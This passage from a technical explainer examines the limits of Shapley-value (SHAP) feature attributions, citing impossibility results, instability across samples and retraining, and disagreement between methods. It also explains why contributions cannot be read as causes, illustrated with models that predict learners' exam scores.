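Kumar and colleagues trace part of the problem to the additivity axiom, which suits models that are sums. Their counterexample is a model that multiplies its features. For example, suppose a model predicts a score of 60 + 4PQ, where P and Q are independent and both average 0. A learner with P = 2 and Q = 0.5 has a predicted score of 64. Knowing only one feature leaves the expected prediction at 60, because the other averages 0. The extra 4 points appear only when both are known, so the breakdown gives each feature +2. But raising P by one unit would add 2 points to this learner's predicted score, while raising Q by one unit would add 8.

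Kumar and colleagues show that this holds for any product of independent features centred on 0. Each of the d features gets 1/d of the total, whatever the features' values. So for products, Shapley's rule splits the total equally, as the rival rule without additivity does. They conclude that Shapley values are as uninformative about which change would move the prediction most in non-additive models as the equal split is in linear ones. That conclusion is fair for pure products but too broad for a model that is mostly a sum with weak interactions, because the contributions stay close to those of the sum.

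### A general impossibility result

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no way of reading the contributions reliably shows how the model would respond to a change unless the reader knows more about the model. The theorems cover every explanation method that is *complete* and *linear*. A complete method satisfies the efficiency axiom, so its contributions add up. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature the contribution it would get from its own function alone. Interventional Shapley values meet both conditions, but conditional ones can violate linearity, as they did when correlation changed the quiz contribution from −4 to −2.4.

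The main theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the learner's value, and some of the background data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. Bilodeau and colleagues say that the result extends to features with more than a few distinct values, such as quiz counts.
- The class of possible models is rich. It must include models that behave in any specified way near the learner and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify, while linear models do not.

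Under these assumptions, any behaviour near the learner, such as a prediction that rises with study hours, can occur with any value of the feature's contribution in some model in the class, because the contribution also depends on predictions for learners far away. Suppose a model with one feature predicts 58 for a learner. If the average prediction is 50, the contribution is +8. If the model predicted higher scores for distant learners, so that the average was 66, the contribution would be −8, although its predictions near this learner had not changed. A reader who sees only the contribution therefore cannot tell whether the prediction rises or falls with the feature near this learner.

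Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a hypothesis test. A reader looks at the contributions and decides between two claims about the model, for instance that the prediction rises with the feature (the null hypothesis) or that it falls (the alternative). *Specificity* is the probability that the reader correctly keeps the null hypothesis, and *sensitivity* is the probability that they correctly reject it, each taken for the least favourable model that fits the claim. The theorem states that

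$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignores the contributions and tosses a coin already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The result applies to whether to raise or lower a feature, which is a basic question in recourse, and to whether the model responds to the feature at all.

This is a worst-case guarantee, and training might rarely produce the worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore add an average-case result for a very simple class of models, axⁿ − x, where n is fixed at 2 or more and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. For a person at x = 1, and background data in which xⁿ averages between 1/2 and 1, the contribution and the slope have opposite signs in between a quarter and a half of the models.

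### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and the ages of abalone, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten neural networks and picked 20 test cases. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. The recourse task was to tell from an explanation whether raising the feature gave a higher average output than lowering it. The spurious-feature task was to tell from an explanation whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature.

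SHAP was close to random guessing in almost all of these tests, and so was Integrated Gradients, another complete and linear method. Three simpler methods, which use only the model's behaviour near the case, sometimes did much better on the tabular data. The gradient is the model's slope at the case, SmoothGrad averages the slope over slightly altered copies of the case, and LIME fits a linear model to predictions for such copies. These methods also failed in many tests, and on images every method was close to guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tabular data were simple enough for the local slope to be a good guide. They found similar results when they moved features by as little as 1% or as much as 50% of the range.

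The recourse result is weaker evidence against SHAP than it looks, because the test counted a high contribution as evidence for raising the feature. That rule would also fail on the linear marks model, where the learner with few quizzes has a contribution of −4 and a learner with many has +4, yet more quizzes would raise both predicted scores. A reader who considered whether each learner was above or below the average would get both cases right. SHAP also did poorly on the spurious-feature task, where this objection does not apply because the task used only the size of the contribution.

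Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on changed inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change to ten features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change. Answering one question about one learner takes far fewer runs. Running the essay model once with the draft added returns 50, which is enough to tell whether a draft alone would help.

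### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva, who study explanation using formal logic, argue that Shapley values can rank features in the wrong order of importance. They judge the ranking by each feature's *relevance*. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at a person's values guarantees the model's prediction, whatever values the other features take. The set is minimal if dropping any feature makes it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

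Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, illustrate the definition with a model that has three yes-or-no features and returns the value of one of the last two, depending on the first. In a college, the first could record whether a learner is on the coursework route, and the others whether they passed the coursework and the mock exam. The model predicts a pass if the learner passed the assessment for their own route. For a learner on the coursework route who failed the coursework but passed the mock exam, the route and the coursework result guarantee a predicted fail, so the mock exam is irrelevant. But if all combinations of values are equally common, the mock exam gets a contribution of +0.125, because passing it raises the expected prediction when the route is unknown.

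An irrelevant feature can even have the largest contribution. In *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), Huang and Marques-Silva give a function that returns 1 if the fourth feature is 1 and exactly two of the other three are 1, and 0 otherwise. Such a function could predict that learners will attend a catch-up session if they have signed up and handed in exactly two of three assignments. For a learner who has signed up and handed in all three, the prediction is 0, and the contributions are −0.12 for each assignment and +0.17 for signing up. Yet cancelling the sign-up would leave the prediction at 0, while withdrawing any one assignment would change it to 1. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that such cases exist for any number of features from four up.

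*Explainability is Not a Game*, an article by the same two researchers in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up, from 0 to 7. The model predicts one activity for every honours student. For the others, it predicts four if they study arts and come from a non-urban household, seven if they study arts and come from an urban one, and none if they study humanities or sciences. The student whose prediction is explained is an honours student in the sciences from an urban household. The only single change that would alter her prediction is losing honours status, which would lower it from 1 to 0. Her Shapley contributions are 0 for honours status, +0.08 for the urban household and −0.5 for studying sciences.

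The zero results from two opposite effects cancelling out. If her subject is unknown, learning that she is an honours student lowers the expected prediction, because it rules out her being a non-honours arts student with many activities. If she is already known to study sciences, it raises the expected prediction. Changing the predictions for non-honours arts students from four and seven to two and three gives honours status the largest contribution, +0.28, although none of those students shares her honours status or subject.

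Huang and Marques-Silva measured how common such cases are by checking every function of four yes-or-no features except the two that always return the same value. An irrelevant feature could have a nonzero contribution in more than 99% of the functions, outrank a relevant feature in more than 55%, and have the largest contribution of all in 1.9%. These are shares of all possible functions, not of the models colleges train or the predictions learners see, so they don't show how often a real chart would mislead in this way.

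A feature can be relevant even when changing it alone would not change the prediction. For a learner on the coursework route who passed both the coursework and the mock exam, the route is relevant because it forms a minimal sufficient set with the coursework result. Its contribution is 0, which Huang and Marques-Silva count as a fault. But switching this learner to the exam route would not change the prediction, so 0 happens to be the right answer to a question about that one change.

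Their group no longer argues for giving up Shapley values altogether. *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* (Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé, 2025) proposes a new definition of the scores that avoids the known flaws. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) describes changes to existing software that remove some of the flaws with negligible loss of speed. The group still objects to the usual scores, and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the use of Shapley values in explanation a prime example of a provable lack of rigour.

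### The answer to a different question

Shapley values can be defended as describing averages rather than the effect of a single change. In that sense, the −5 for the missing draft is correct, and so is the +0.17 for signing up, because people who sign up are more likely to attend than people in general. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) stress that, contrary to popular belief, Shapley values do not approximate the model near the case and are unrelated to its slope there.

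The college example supports this defence. If the software explains whether the predicted number of activities is exactly one, rather than how large it is, honours status gets +0.5 and the other two features get 0. The original ranking looked absurd because it explained the size of the prediction, when the question was what fixed it at one.

This justifies the calculation but not the learner's reading of it. If the number beside the draft is an average over learners with and without a revision, it does not mean that submitting a draft would restore 5 points to the predicted score. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for rich classes of models, such an average places no limit on how the prediction would respond to a nearby change.

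### When the simple reading is exact

The two questions have the same answer when the model is *additive*, meaning that it adds up separate functions of each feature:

$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_d(x_d)$$

Each function g can be a curve, but no feature affects what another one does. The interventional contribution of feature j is then

$$\phi_j = g_j(x_j) - \mathbb{E}[g_j(X_j)],$$

which is the height of the feature's curve at the learner's value minus its average height. If the software replaces the learner's value with each background learner's value in turn, the predicted score changes by exactly −φ on average, whatever the other features are. Two such replacements change it by the sum of both contributions.

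In a linear model, moving a feature to its average value removes its contribution, so the predicted score of a below-average learner with a contribution of −5 would rise by 5 points. In a curved model, the change may not match the contribution. The learner at h = 1.5 has a contribution of +8.75, but moving to the average, h = 0, lowers the predicted score by only 3.75 points, from 58.75 to 55. This is because the contribution is measured from the average prediction, which differs from the prediction for an average learner.

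Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional Shapley values recover the separate functions of an additive model even if the features are correlated, while conditional values generally do so only if the features are independent. They trained an additive model on a travel dataset and calculated the feature contributions with Kernel SHAP. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

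A contribution still gives only one point on that curve. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) calls an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions for other people that the explained person's prediction alone would allow. The paper proves that interventional SHAP is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and even for additive models built from such trees. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite number of other people in tiny regions, give each of them any prediction, and still produce the same breakdown for the explained person. SHAP remains uninformative in this sense even if we also see the breakdowns for finitely many other people.

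SHAP is informative for trees of limited depth. Günther and colleagues say that their results do not make explanations wrong or useless, since a rough guide can be enough for exploring data or finding bugs. Their standard is strict because it is based on what a reader can rule out with certainty rather than what is probable. They conclude that a breakdown should come with information about the model's complexity, which an ordinary bar chart leaves out.

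### What interaction values add

Bordt and von Luxburg also show where an interaction goes in an ordinary breakdown. They split the prediction into the base value, an effect for each feature alone, and a further effect for each combination of features. Write $f_i$ for the change in the expected prediction when only feature i is known, and $f_{ij}$ for whatever knowing both i and j adds beyond their separate effects. The Shapley value is

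$$\phi_i = f_i + \tfrac12\sum_{j} f_{ij} + \tfrac13\sum_{j<k} f_{ijk} + \dots + \tfrac1d f_{12\dots d}$$

The Shapley method therefore divides each interaction equally among the features involved. In the earlier model 60 + 6P + 4Q + 4PQ, the learner at −1 on both features has separate effects of −6 and −4 and an interaction of +4. Each feature gets half of the interaction, or +2, which gives the contributions of −4 and −2. A feature's contribution can also be 0 because its own effect and its shares of several interactions cancel out.

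Showing the interaction separately distinguishes the three essay models:

| Model | Draft alone | Revision alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points if both submitted | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| 5 points for each | −5 | −5 | 0 |
| 10 points if either submitted | 0 | 0 | −10 |

The points a draft would add to the predicted score equal the sum of the draft's own effect and the interaction, with the sign of that sum reversed. This gives 0, 5 and 10 points, which match the gains found by running the models. With more features, the sum must include every interaction that involves the draft.

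Bordt and von Luxburg's *n-Shapley values* list effects for groups of up to n features. Setting n to 1 gives the ordinary breakdown, and setting it to 2 adds pairs. The list is exact if the model contains no interactions among more than n features; otherwise the method spreads larger interactions over the smaller groups. This solves the problem in the draft and revision example. It doesn't solve the one in the study hours example, because the learner needed the slope and the effects are still measured from the background data.

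The lists also grow quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs, and a random forest that Bordt and von Luxburg trained to predict income relied on interactions among many more than two features at a time. Interactions among many features are also hard to estimate. In their simulations, they could estimate a three-way interaction precisely with enough samples, but a seven-way interaction would have required too many samples to be practical. With too few samples, the software reported nonexistent effects for smaller groups of features.

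Another option is to avoid interactions when building the model. On four datasets, Bordt and von Luxburg compared additive models with boosted trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which predict from the most similar cases. The additive models did fairly well, but on the more complex datasets at least one model with interactions was usually slightly more accurate. A college that accepts slightly lower accuracy can show an ordinary breakdown in which no contribution depends on the learner's other features.

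## Would the same learner get the same breakdown again?

Anyone who repeats the calculation for the learner in the linear example gets −6, −4 and 0 every time. In a working system, the same learner could see different bars for four reasons:

- The software estimates the contributions from a sample.
- Someone chooses different background data.
- The developer retrains the model.
- The software uses a different explanation method.

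More computing can reduce only the error caused by sampling. Different background data change what the score is compared with, retraining changes the model, and another method may measure something different.

### Sampling error

The software often cannot go through every order of the features, or compare the learner with everyone in a large cohort, so it takes samples. Suppose it compares the learner with 100 others drawn at random. Their average prior grade will rarely be exactly 0. The typical error in an average of 100 standardised values is 1/√100 = 0.1, which becomes 0.6 points when multiplied by the coefficient of 6. In most runs, the prior grade bar would fall between −7.2 and −4.8.

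The same reasoning works for other models. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that a contribution measured against a background set is the average of the contributions measured against each of its members separately. The usual formula for the error of an average then applies:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\phi_j^{(k)}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{s_j}{\sqrt{K}}$$

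K is the number of background learners, $\phi_j^{(k)}$ is the contribution of feature j when the software compares the learner only with background learner k, and $s_j$ is the standard deviation of these contributions. For prior grade, $s_j$ is 6. Using four times as many background learners halves the error. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) found that, as expected, Shapley values and feature rankings in deep learning models were more stable with larger background sets.

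An error of 0.6 points can change the order of the bars. A learner at −1 on prior grade and −1.4 on quizzes should see a prior-grade bar of −6 points and a quiz bar of −5.6. With 100 background learners, the quiz bar would be longer in about 29% of runs.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured this effect on credit, income and diabetes data. They kept the model and the person fixed and ran the calculation five times, each with a new sample of 100 background records. With a neural network and 45,000 loan records, two runs gave different most important features for the same person 42.9% of the time. Choosing the 100 records more carefully lowered this to 32.0%. On two much smaller datasets, the leading feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs.

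The contributions themselves had changed very little, even on the loan data. Their order probably changed because several were close in size. This may also be why confident predictions did not always get stable explanations. A message that names a learner's "main reason" is therefore less repeatable than the contributions it is based on.

Tree-based models avoid some of this variation. TreeSHAP calculates the contributions exactly for a given set of trees, and its path-dependent version needs no background sample, so a fixed model gives the learner the same breakdown each time. For other models, a developer can store the background sample and reuse it, which makes the breakdown repeatable but not more accurate.

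### A different comparison group

Suppose 60% of the cohort passed, and those who passed average 0.4 on prior grade and 0.6 on quizzes. For the cohort to average 0, the rest must average −0.6 and −0.9. The learner at −1 on every feature, with a predicted score of 50, gets these breakdowns:

| Compared with | Base value | Prior grade | Quizzes | Forum posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole cohort | 60 | −6 | −4 | 0 |
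| Those who passed | 64.8 | −8.4 | −6.4 | 0 |
| Those who did not pass | 52.8 | −2.4 | −0.4 | 0 |

The first row is the average of the other two, weighted by 60% and 40%. Comparing this learner with those who passed makes both negative bars longer. For another learner, the same comparison can change a bar's sign, as the foundation-route comparison did. Someone at +0.3 on quizzes gets +1.2 against the whole cohort but 4 × (0.3 − 0.6) = −1.2 against those who passed, because they completed more quizzes than the average learner but fewer than the average learner who passed.

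*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) points out that a suitable background can be hard to choose. In a model that only adds up its features, a background of zeros makes each contribution equal to the feature's own value, which is easy to read. But a developer would have to know how the model works to see that zeros are suitable.

Some developers save computing time by replacing the background data with the averages of clusters of similar records. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs much more alike but could move them away from the breakdown based on the full training data. The breakdown can shift because the cluster averages form a different comparison group. They compared the three most important features with those from the full data and counted how often the mismatch exceeded a benchmark based on randomly perturbed rankings. For a decision tree on the loan data,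 the mismatch exceeded the benchmark in 89% of comparisons with cluster averages and 6% with ordinary random samples.

### A retrained model

Suppose a college retrains its model on a new cohort and the equation changes from 60 + 6P + 4Q to 60 + 5P + 5Q. The learner at −1 still has a predicted score of 50, but the bars change from −6 and −4 to −5 and −5. When two features are nearly duplicates, retraining may change the separate bars a lot but their sum very little.

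Hwang and colleagues retrained models with different random seeds and compared the resulting changes in the explanations with those caused by drawing a new background sample. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, with 392 and 988 people. On the two datasets with about 45,000 people, the background sample mattered more. Many courses have only hundreds of learners, so retraining may be the bigger concern for them, although the study included no course data. Retraining on a new cohort would also add variation that changing the random seed does not.

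Padi, Morampudi and colleagues (2026), in *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing*, did use educational data. It came from the online tutoring platform ASSISTments, with 2,062 learners in one dataset and 18,022 in the other. Knowledge-tracing models estimate whether a learner will answer the next item correctly. For each dataset, they trained an XGBoost model 15 times, each time on a random 70% of the learners. The model used 13 features, such as the problem's difficulty and the learner's past accuracy on the skill. They then ranked the features by the average size of their TreeSHAP contributions for learners outside the training data.

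The ranking of features hardly changed across the selections of learners, the random seeds and the two versions of TreeSHAP. Rank correlations, which are 1 for identical orders, were between 0.989 and 1.000, and the same three features always came top. The sizes of the contributions were less stable than their order. On the larger dataset, the average contribution of past accuracy on the skill was 0.322 in the path-dependent version and 0.280 in the interventional one.

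The 15 runs are weaker evidence of stability than their number suggests. Padi and colleagues set each random selection by adding the number of the run (one of five) to the seed (0, 1 or 2), which gives only seven different selections, and any two of these share many learners. All the learners used the same platform, so the result is little evidence of what would happen with a later cohort or a different course.

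Padi and colleagues also checked whether the model depended on the top-ranked features. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen incorrect one. Removing the top five features and retraining lowered the AUC on the larger dataset from 0.777 to 0.647, while removing five random features lowered it to 0.750 on average. Two simpler ranking methods did about as well. The test therefore shows that Shapley values identified useful features, but not that they did so better than simpler methods.

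Even a faithful explanation depends on a sound model, as an error in the smaller dataset shows. The original file repeated each answer once for every skill the question covered, so a feature meant to record accuracy on the previous ten answers could include a copy of the answer being predicted. This feature had the largest average contribution, 1.384. After Padi and colleagues removed the copies, its contribution fell to 0.213, the fifth largest. The first explanation correctly showed that the model relied on the feature, but the model could not have relied on it in the same way in a live course.

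These rankings average over thousands of answers, but a learner sees a single breakdown. Padi and colleagues did not test whether an individual breakdown stays the same after retraining, and they call this their most consequential unfinished work. If retraining swaps the top two features for one learner and makes the opposite swap for another, the overall ranking may not change. One learner in their examples had log-odds contributions of −1.254 from recent accuracy and −1.221 from past accuracy on the skill. A slightly different model could easily reverse that order.

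### A different explanation method

Swamy, Krco and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Explainers*, compared five explanation methods on five online courses from the Swiss university EPFL. For each course, they trained a neural network on weekly records of 42 kinds of behaviour, such as time spent on problems and the share of videos watched, to predict who would pass. They explained the predictions for 100 learners per course, half of whom had passed. Two of the methods were versions of SHAP. Of the other three, LIME fits a simple model around one prediction, DiCE searches for *counterfactuals* (small changes to the record that would reverse the prediction), and CEM looks for features that must be absent for the prediction to stay the same.

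The explanations depended more on the method than on the course. The two versions of SHAP gave very similar results, DiCE was fairly close to them, and LIME was furthest from the rest. In a ten-week course on signal processing, LIME gave high importance to a few features, all from the second half of the course. The SHAP methods spread importance over many more features and weeks.

SHAP and LIME can disagree even when both are correct. In the earlier curved model of study hours, the learner at h = 1.5 has a Shapley value of +8.75, but LIME would find a slope of about −5, because it describes the effect of small changes from the learner's current hours. Swamy and colleagues could not have detected opposite signs like these, because they compared only the sizes of the scores.

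Swamy and colleagues also looked for evidence about which method was right. The signal processing instructor gave them a map of which weeks' skills depended on earlier weeks. They trained a model to predict performance on the week 5 assignment and checked whether the explanations picked out week 4, which taught skills needed for it. SHAP, LIME and CEM all did so in part. For week 9, LIME missed the earlier weeks that the map marked as prerequisites. But the map describes the curriculum, and the neural network may not have relied on the same dependencies. If it predicted well from week 9 behaviour alone, a faithful explanation would leave out the earlier weeks too.

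In *Explainable Machine Learning for Student Performance Prediction*, Lu, Rajendra and colleagues (2026) examined whether SHAP and counterfactuals agree as a course goes on. They used 42 assessment scores from each of 244 students on a programming course, and trained a neural network to predict from the scores so far whether a student would finish with a C or better. For the 67 students in the final semester, they ranked the assessments with Gradient SHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, and with DiCE, which generates counterfactuals. In the DiCE ranking, an assessment was important if many of the counterfactuals changed its score.

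The share of assessments with exactly the same rank in both lists fell to nearly zero by the end of the course. Much of that fall would occur even if the orders were random, because two random orders agree on average on one position in five for five items and one in 42 for 42 items. The rank correlation is more informative because its expected value for random orders is 0 regardless of the number of items. It levelled off near 0.2, which means that the two methods put about 60% of pairs of assessments in the same order and 40% in the opposite order.

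Lu and colleagues also compared the SHAP ranking of each student's assessments during the course with the ranking at the end. When 20 scores were available, just over half of those assessments were in the final top 20. A random final ranking would include about 48% of them, so this is little evidence of stability. It isn't evidence of error either, because the model had 22 more scores by the end and could reasonably weigh the early ones differently.

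SHAP and DiCE agreed only weakly overall, but both ranked Homework 1 to 4 and Homework 6 among the most influential early assessments. Lu and colleagues suggest that instructors start with the assessments that both methods select for a student. If the methods have no assessments in common, the instructor chooses between SHAP's explanation of the prediction and DiCE's proposed changes. They present agreement as a rule of thumb that increases confidence, not as evidence about causes, and they did not test whether following it helps students.

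Agreement between explanation methods is weak evidence of correctness when the methods share a source of error. Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP estimate the same quantity, so if they use the same unsuitable background data, their results will agree even though the comparison is unsuitable. Methods that work differently still explain the same model, so if that model relies on a leaked answer, as in the ASSISTments data, a good SHAP explanation and a good counterfactual should both point to that answer.

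Kernel SHAP and Permutation SHAP are meant to estimate the same quantity, so if they give different values for the same model, learner and background data, at least one estimate is inaccurate. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (Swamy, 2025) explores training models to make their explanations more consistent. This may spare learners some contradictory charts, but agreement that a model was trained to produce is not independent evidence that the explanations are correct.

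### Putting an interval around a contribution

The simplest way to show sampling error is to repeat the calculation and report the range of results, as Hwang and colleagues recommend. An interval of this kind shows how precisely the software has calculated a bar for one particular model. It does not show how different the bar might have been if the college had trained the model on other learners. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, point out that most earlier intervals for Shapley values leave out this second kind of uncertainty. Their method, RuleSHAP, includes it:

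1. RuleSHAP fits a linear model and grows decision trees on whatever that model leaves unexplained. It trains the trees on simulated outcomes instead of the real ones, which makes them less likely to pick up chance patterns.
2. It turns the branches of the trees into yes-or-no rules. In a course, one might be "fewer than five quizzes and a prior grade below 50".
3. It fits a Bayesian regression to the original features and the rules. This produces thousands of plausible sets of coefficients rather than a single set, and pulls coefficients towards 0 unless the data support them.
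4. It calculates the interventional Shapley values for every set of coefficients. The middle 95% of a feature's values form its *credible interval*.

Spadaccini and colleagues tried RuleSHAP on data from 10,000 people in a Dutch health study, after adding four features of pure noise. The noise features got contributions near 0, none of them significant. In simulations with 500 to 3,000 people, RuleSHAP flagged noise features less often than two other Bayesian methods and detected real effects more often. But with small samples it missed an entirely curved effect, because the data gave too little support to the rules needed to capture it.

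RuleSHAP would be hard to use in many courses at present. Fitting it on a computing cluster took about six hours for 1,000 people and nearly five days for 5,000, although Spadaccini and colleagues say most applications would need fewer repetitions. It is also a separate prediction model, so a college that uses XGBoost could not simply add RuleSHAP's intervals to its existing charts. The tests used health records and simulated data, not learners' records. Spadaccini and colleagues also say the intervals do not support causal conclusions.

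The right interval depends on the question. A learner who wants to know why the software predicted 50 needs an interval showing how accurately it calculated the bars for the model in use. A teacher who wants to know whether quizzes predict exam marks in general needs an interval that also includes the uncertainty from training. Neither interval accounts for the choice of comparison group. If the college compared the learner at +0.3 on quizzes with those who passed instead of the whole cohort, that learner's quiz bar would change from +1.2 to −1.2.

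## When can a contribution be read as a cause of the real score?

Interventional Shapley values, despite their name, describe only how the numbers in a learner's record cause the predicted score. The real score is caused by what the learner knows and does. More data and computing would therefore narrow the interval around a quiz bar but would not show whether doing quizzes raises exam marks.

### A quiz bar four times too long

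Suppose exam marks on the learner's course arise as follows:

$$\text{real score} = 60 + 6P + Q + 5M + \text{noise}$$

M is motivation, standardised like the features. The college does not measure it. Motivated learners complete more quizzes, so M and Q have a correlation of 0.6. Motivation is unrelated to prior grade. Forum posts are correlated with quizzes but have no effect on the exam, and they give no information about motivation beyond what the quiz count provides.

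The developer has to predict the exam mark from prior grade, quizzes and forum posts. If the variables follow a normal distribution, a learner with quiz count Q has an expected motivation of 0.6Q. Putting this in place of M gives the best possible prediction from the three features:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{real score} \mid P, Q, F] = 60 + 6P + Q + 5(0.6Q) = 60 + 6P + 4Q$$

This is the same model as before, and the learner at −1 gets the same bars of −6, −4 and 0. But the −4 now combines −1 from the missing quizzes with −3 from the low motivation that a low quiz count suggests.

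If this learner completes one standard deviation more quizzes and stays just as motivated, the predicted score rises by 4 points, from 50 to 54, but the expected real score rises by only 1, from 50 to 51. The prediction was right on average before the change but is now 3 points too high, because the equation adds 3 points for motivation that the learner has not gained.

A larger dataset would not help, since it would only make the estimate of the coefficient of 4 more precise. The bar can even have the wrong sign. Suppose quizzes took time away from revision, so that each extra unit of Q lowered the exam mark by 1, and motivation had a coefficient of 8⅓ instead of 5. The best predictor would still be 60 + 6P + 4Q.

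The causal reading happens to be right for prior grade. Motivation is unrelated to prior grade, so the prior-grade coefficient is 6 in both equations. The chart shows the prior-grade bar and the quiz bar the same way.

### Confounders, mediators and consequences

Motivation is a confounder of quizzes and exam marks. If the college could measure motivation perfectly and add it to the model, the best predictor would be the full equation and the quiz bar would shrink to −1. Adding a rough measure from a questionnaire would leave the bar between −1 and −4.

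A *mediator* is a step between a cause and its outcome, and it can hide a real effect. Suppose tutorials (T) help learners on another course only by getting them to work through more practice problems (W):

$$W = 0.6T + \text{other influences}, \qquad \text{real score} = 60 + 5W + \text{noise}$$

Attending one standard deviation more tutorials raises the expected exam mark by 0.6 × 5 = 3 points. But once the model includes the number of problems, attendance adds nothing to the prediction, so the best predictor is 60 + 5W, where W is the standardized number of problems. A learner at −1 on both features has a predicted score of 55 and sees −5 beside problems and 0 beside tutorials. The 0 is correct because the equation doesn't use attendance, but the learner would be wrong to conclude from it that attending tutorials has no effect on the exam mark.

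Some features are consequences of the outcome. Suppose a support tutor meets with everyone who did badly in the exam, and the developer trains the model on end-of-year records that include these meetings. The model will associate more meetings with lower marks, and a learner who attended several will see a negative bar for that feature. Cancelling the meetings would not have raised the learner's mark, because they took place after the exam. The model also fails if a college uses it during term, because the meetings have not happened yet.

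### A simulation with known effects

The simulated subscription business in SHAP's documentation, where customers who reported more bugs seemed more likely to renew, contains both confounders and mediators. Dillon and colleagues generated 10,000 customers and trained an XGBoost model on eight features. They withheld two variables from the model: how much each customer needed the product and how many bugs the customer encountered. They then compared the SHAP values with the true effect of each feature, which they found by setting the feature to different values in the simulation. They discuss five of the features:

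| Feature | Relationship in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal | Reason for the match or mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Discount | Negative | Slightly positive | Unmeasured need for the product |
| Advertising | Positive | None | Overlap with usage and recent upgrades |
| Sales calls | Too weak | Positive | Other interactions act as a mediator |
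| Economy | About right | Positive | Unrelated to other features and hidden causes |

Colleges offer extra tuition to learners who seem likely to fail, much as sales staff gave larger discounts to customers who seemed unlikely to renew. If a model is trained on the colleges' records, its Shapley explanations could show a negative bar for extra tuition even when the tuition raises marks.

Measuring every confounder is not enough to read a contribution as a cause, as the advertising feature shows. Usage and recent upgrades influenced both advertising and renewal, and the model included both. But XGBoost is biased towards simple models, and advertising summarised several real causes in one number, so the model used advertising in place of those causes.

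Dillon and colleagues corrected this with *double machine learning*, a method for estimating the effect of one feature while adjusting for others:

1. One model predicts advertising from the possible confounders.
2. Another model predicts renewal from the same confounders.
3. A final model checks whether the part of advertising that the confounders don't predict is related to the part of renewal that they don't predict.

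The method correctly found no evidence that advertising affected renewal (P = 0.85). For discounts, it estimated a large negative effect, because it can't adjust for a confounder that nobody measured. It would fail in the same way on the quiz example. After adjusting for prior grade and forum posts, the remaining differences in quiz counts would still partly reflect motivation, so the estimate would be 4. Adjusting for motivation as well would reduce it to 1.

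Sales calls needed the opposite treatment because they led to other interactions with the customer, which encouraged renewal. The model attributed much of the calls' effect to those interactions, and a model trained on sales calls alone came closer to the true effect. An analyst should adjust for confounders and leave out mediators, but the data often can't show whether a variable is a confounder or a mediator. Dillon and colleagues consider adjustment the safer choice when in doubt, because leaving out a confounder tends to create false effects, while adjusting for a mediator tends to hide or divide real ones.

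### A mock exam that outranks the skills behind it

*Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation* (Ma and Tourani, 2020) proves that a feature that is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome can have a larger Shapley value than every true cause. In the paper's example, three independent variables each influence two others in the same way. In a course, the three could be reading, algebra and memory, and the two others a mock exam mark and the real exam mark. The mock exam has no effect on the real one.

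Ma and Tourani divided up the share of variation in the outcome that a linear model explains, which measures importance across a whole dataset rather than for one prediction. The mock exam gets 0.255 and each skill gets 0.165, even though the mock exam explains no further variation once all three skills are known. On its own, the mock exam explains 9/16 of the variation because it reflects all three skills, while a single skill explains 1/4.

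The result applies to Shapley values that measure how informative a feature is, such as conditional values. A linear model fitted to all four features would have a coefficient of 0 for the mock exam, so its interventional contribution would also be 0. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, an indirect cause has a value of 0.219, more than the combined 0.181 of the two direct causes it acts through. They describe both as possibility results, which don't show how often real data behave this way.

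### When a good mark gets a negative bar

A feature that the outcome causes can also distort the contributions of other features. Suppose coursework marks and exam marks both average 60, have the same spread and are unrelated. The module mark is the average of the two. A developer who trains on end-of-year records includes the module mark by mistake, and the model learns the exact rule

$$\text{exam} = 2 \times \text{module mark} - \text{coursework}.$$

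A learner with 70 for coursework and a module mark of 60 has a predicted exam mark of 50. The interventional contributions are 0 for the module mark and −10 for coursework. The conditional contributions are −5 for each. Both methods give the learner's good coursework a negative contribution, although coursework has no effect on the exam mark in this course.

The module mark is a *collider*, a variable with two or more causes. Two unrelated causes become related among people with the same value of the collider. If two learners both have a module mark of 60, the one with better coursework must have done worse in the exam.

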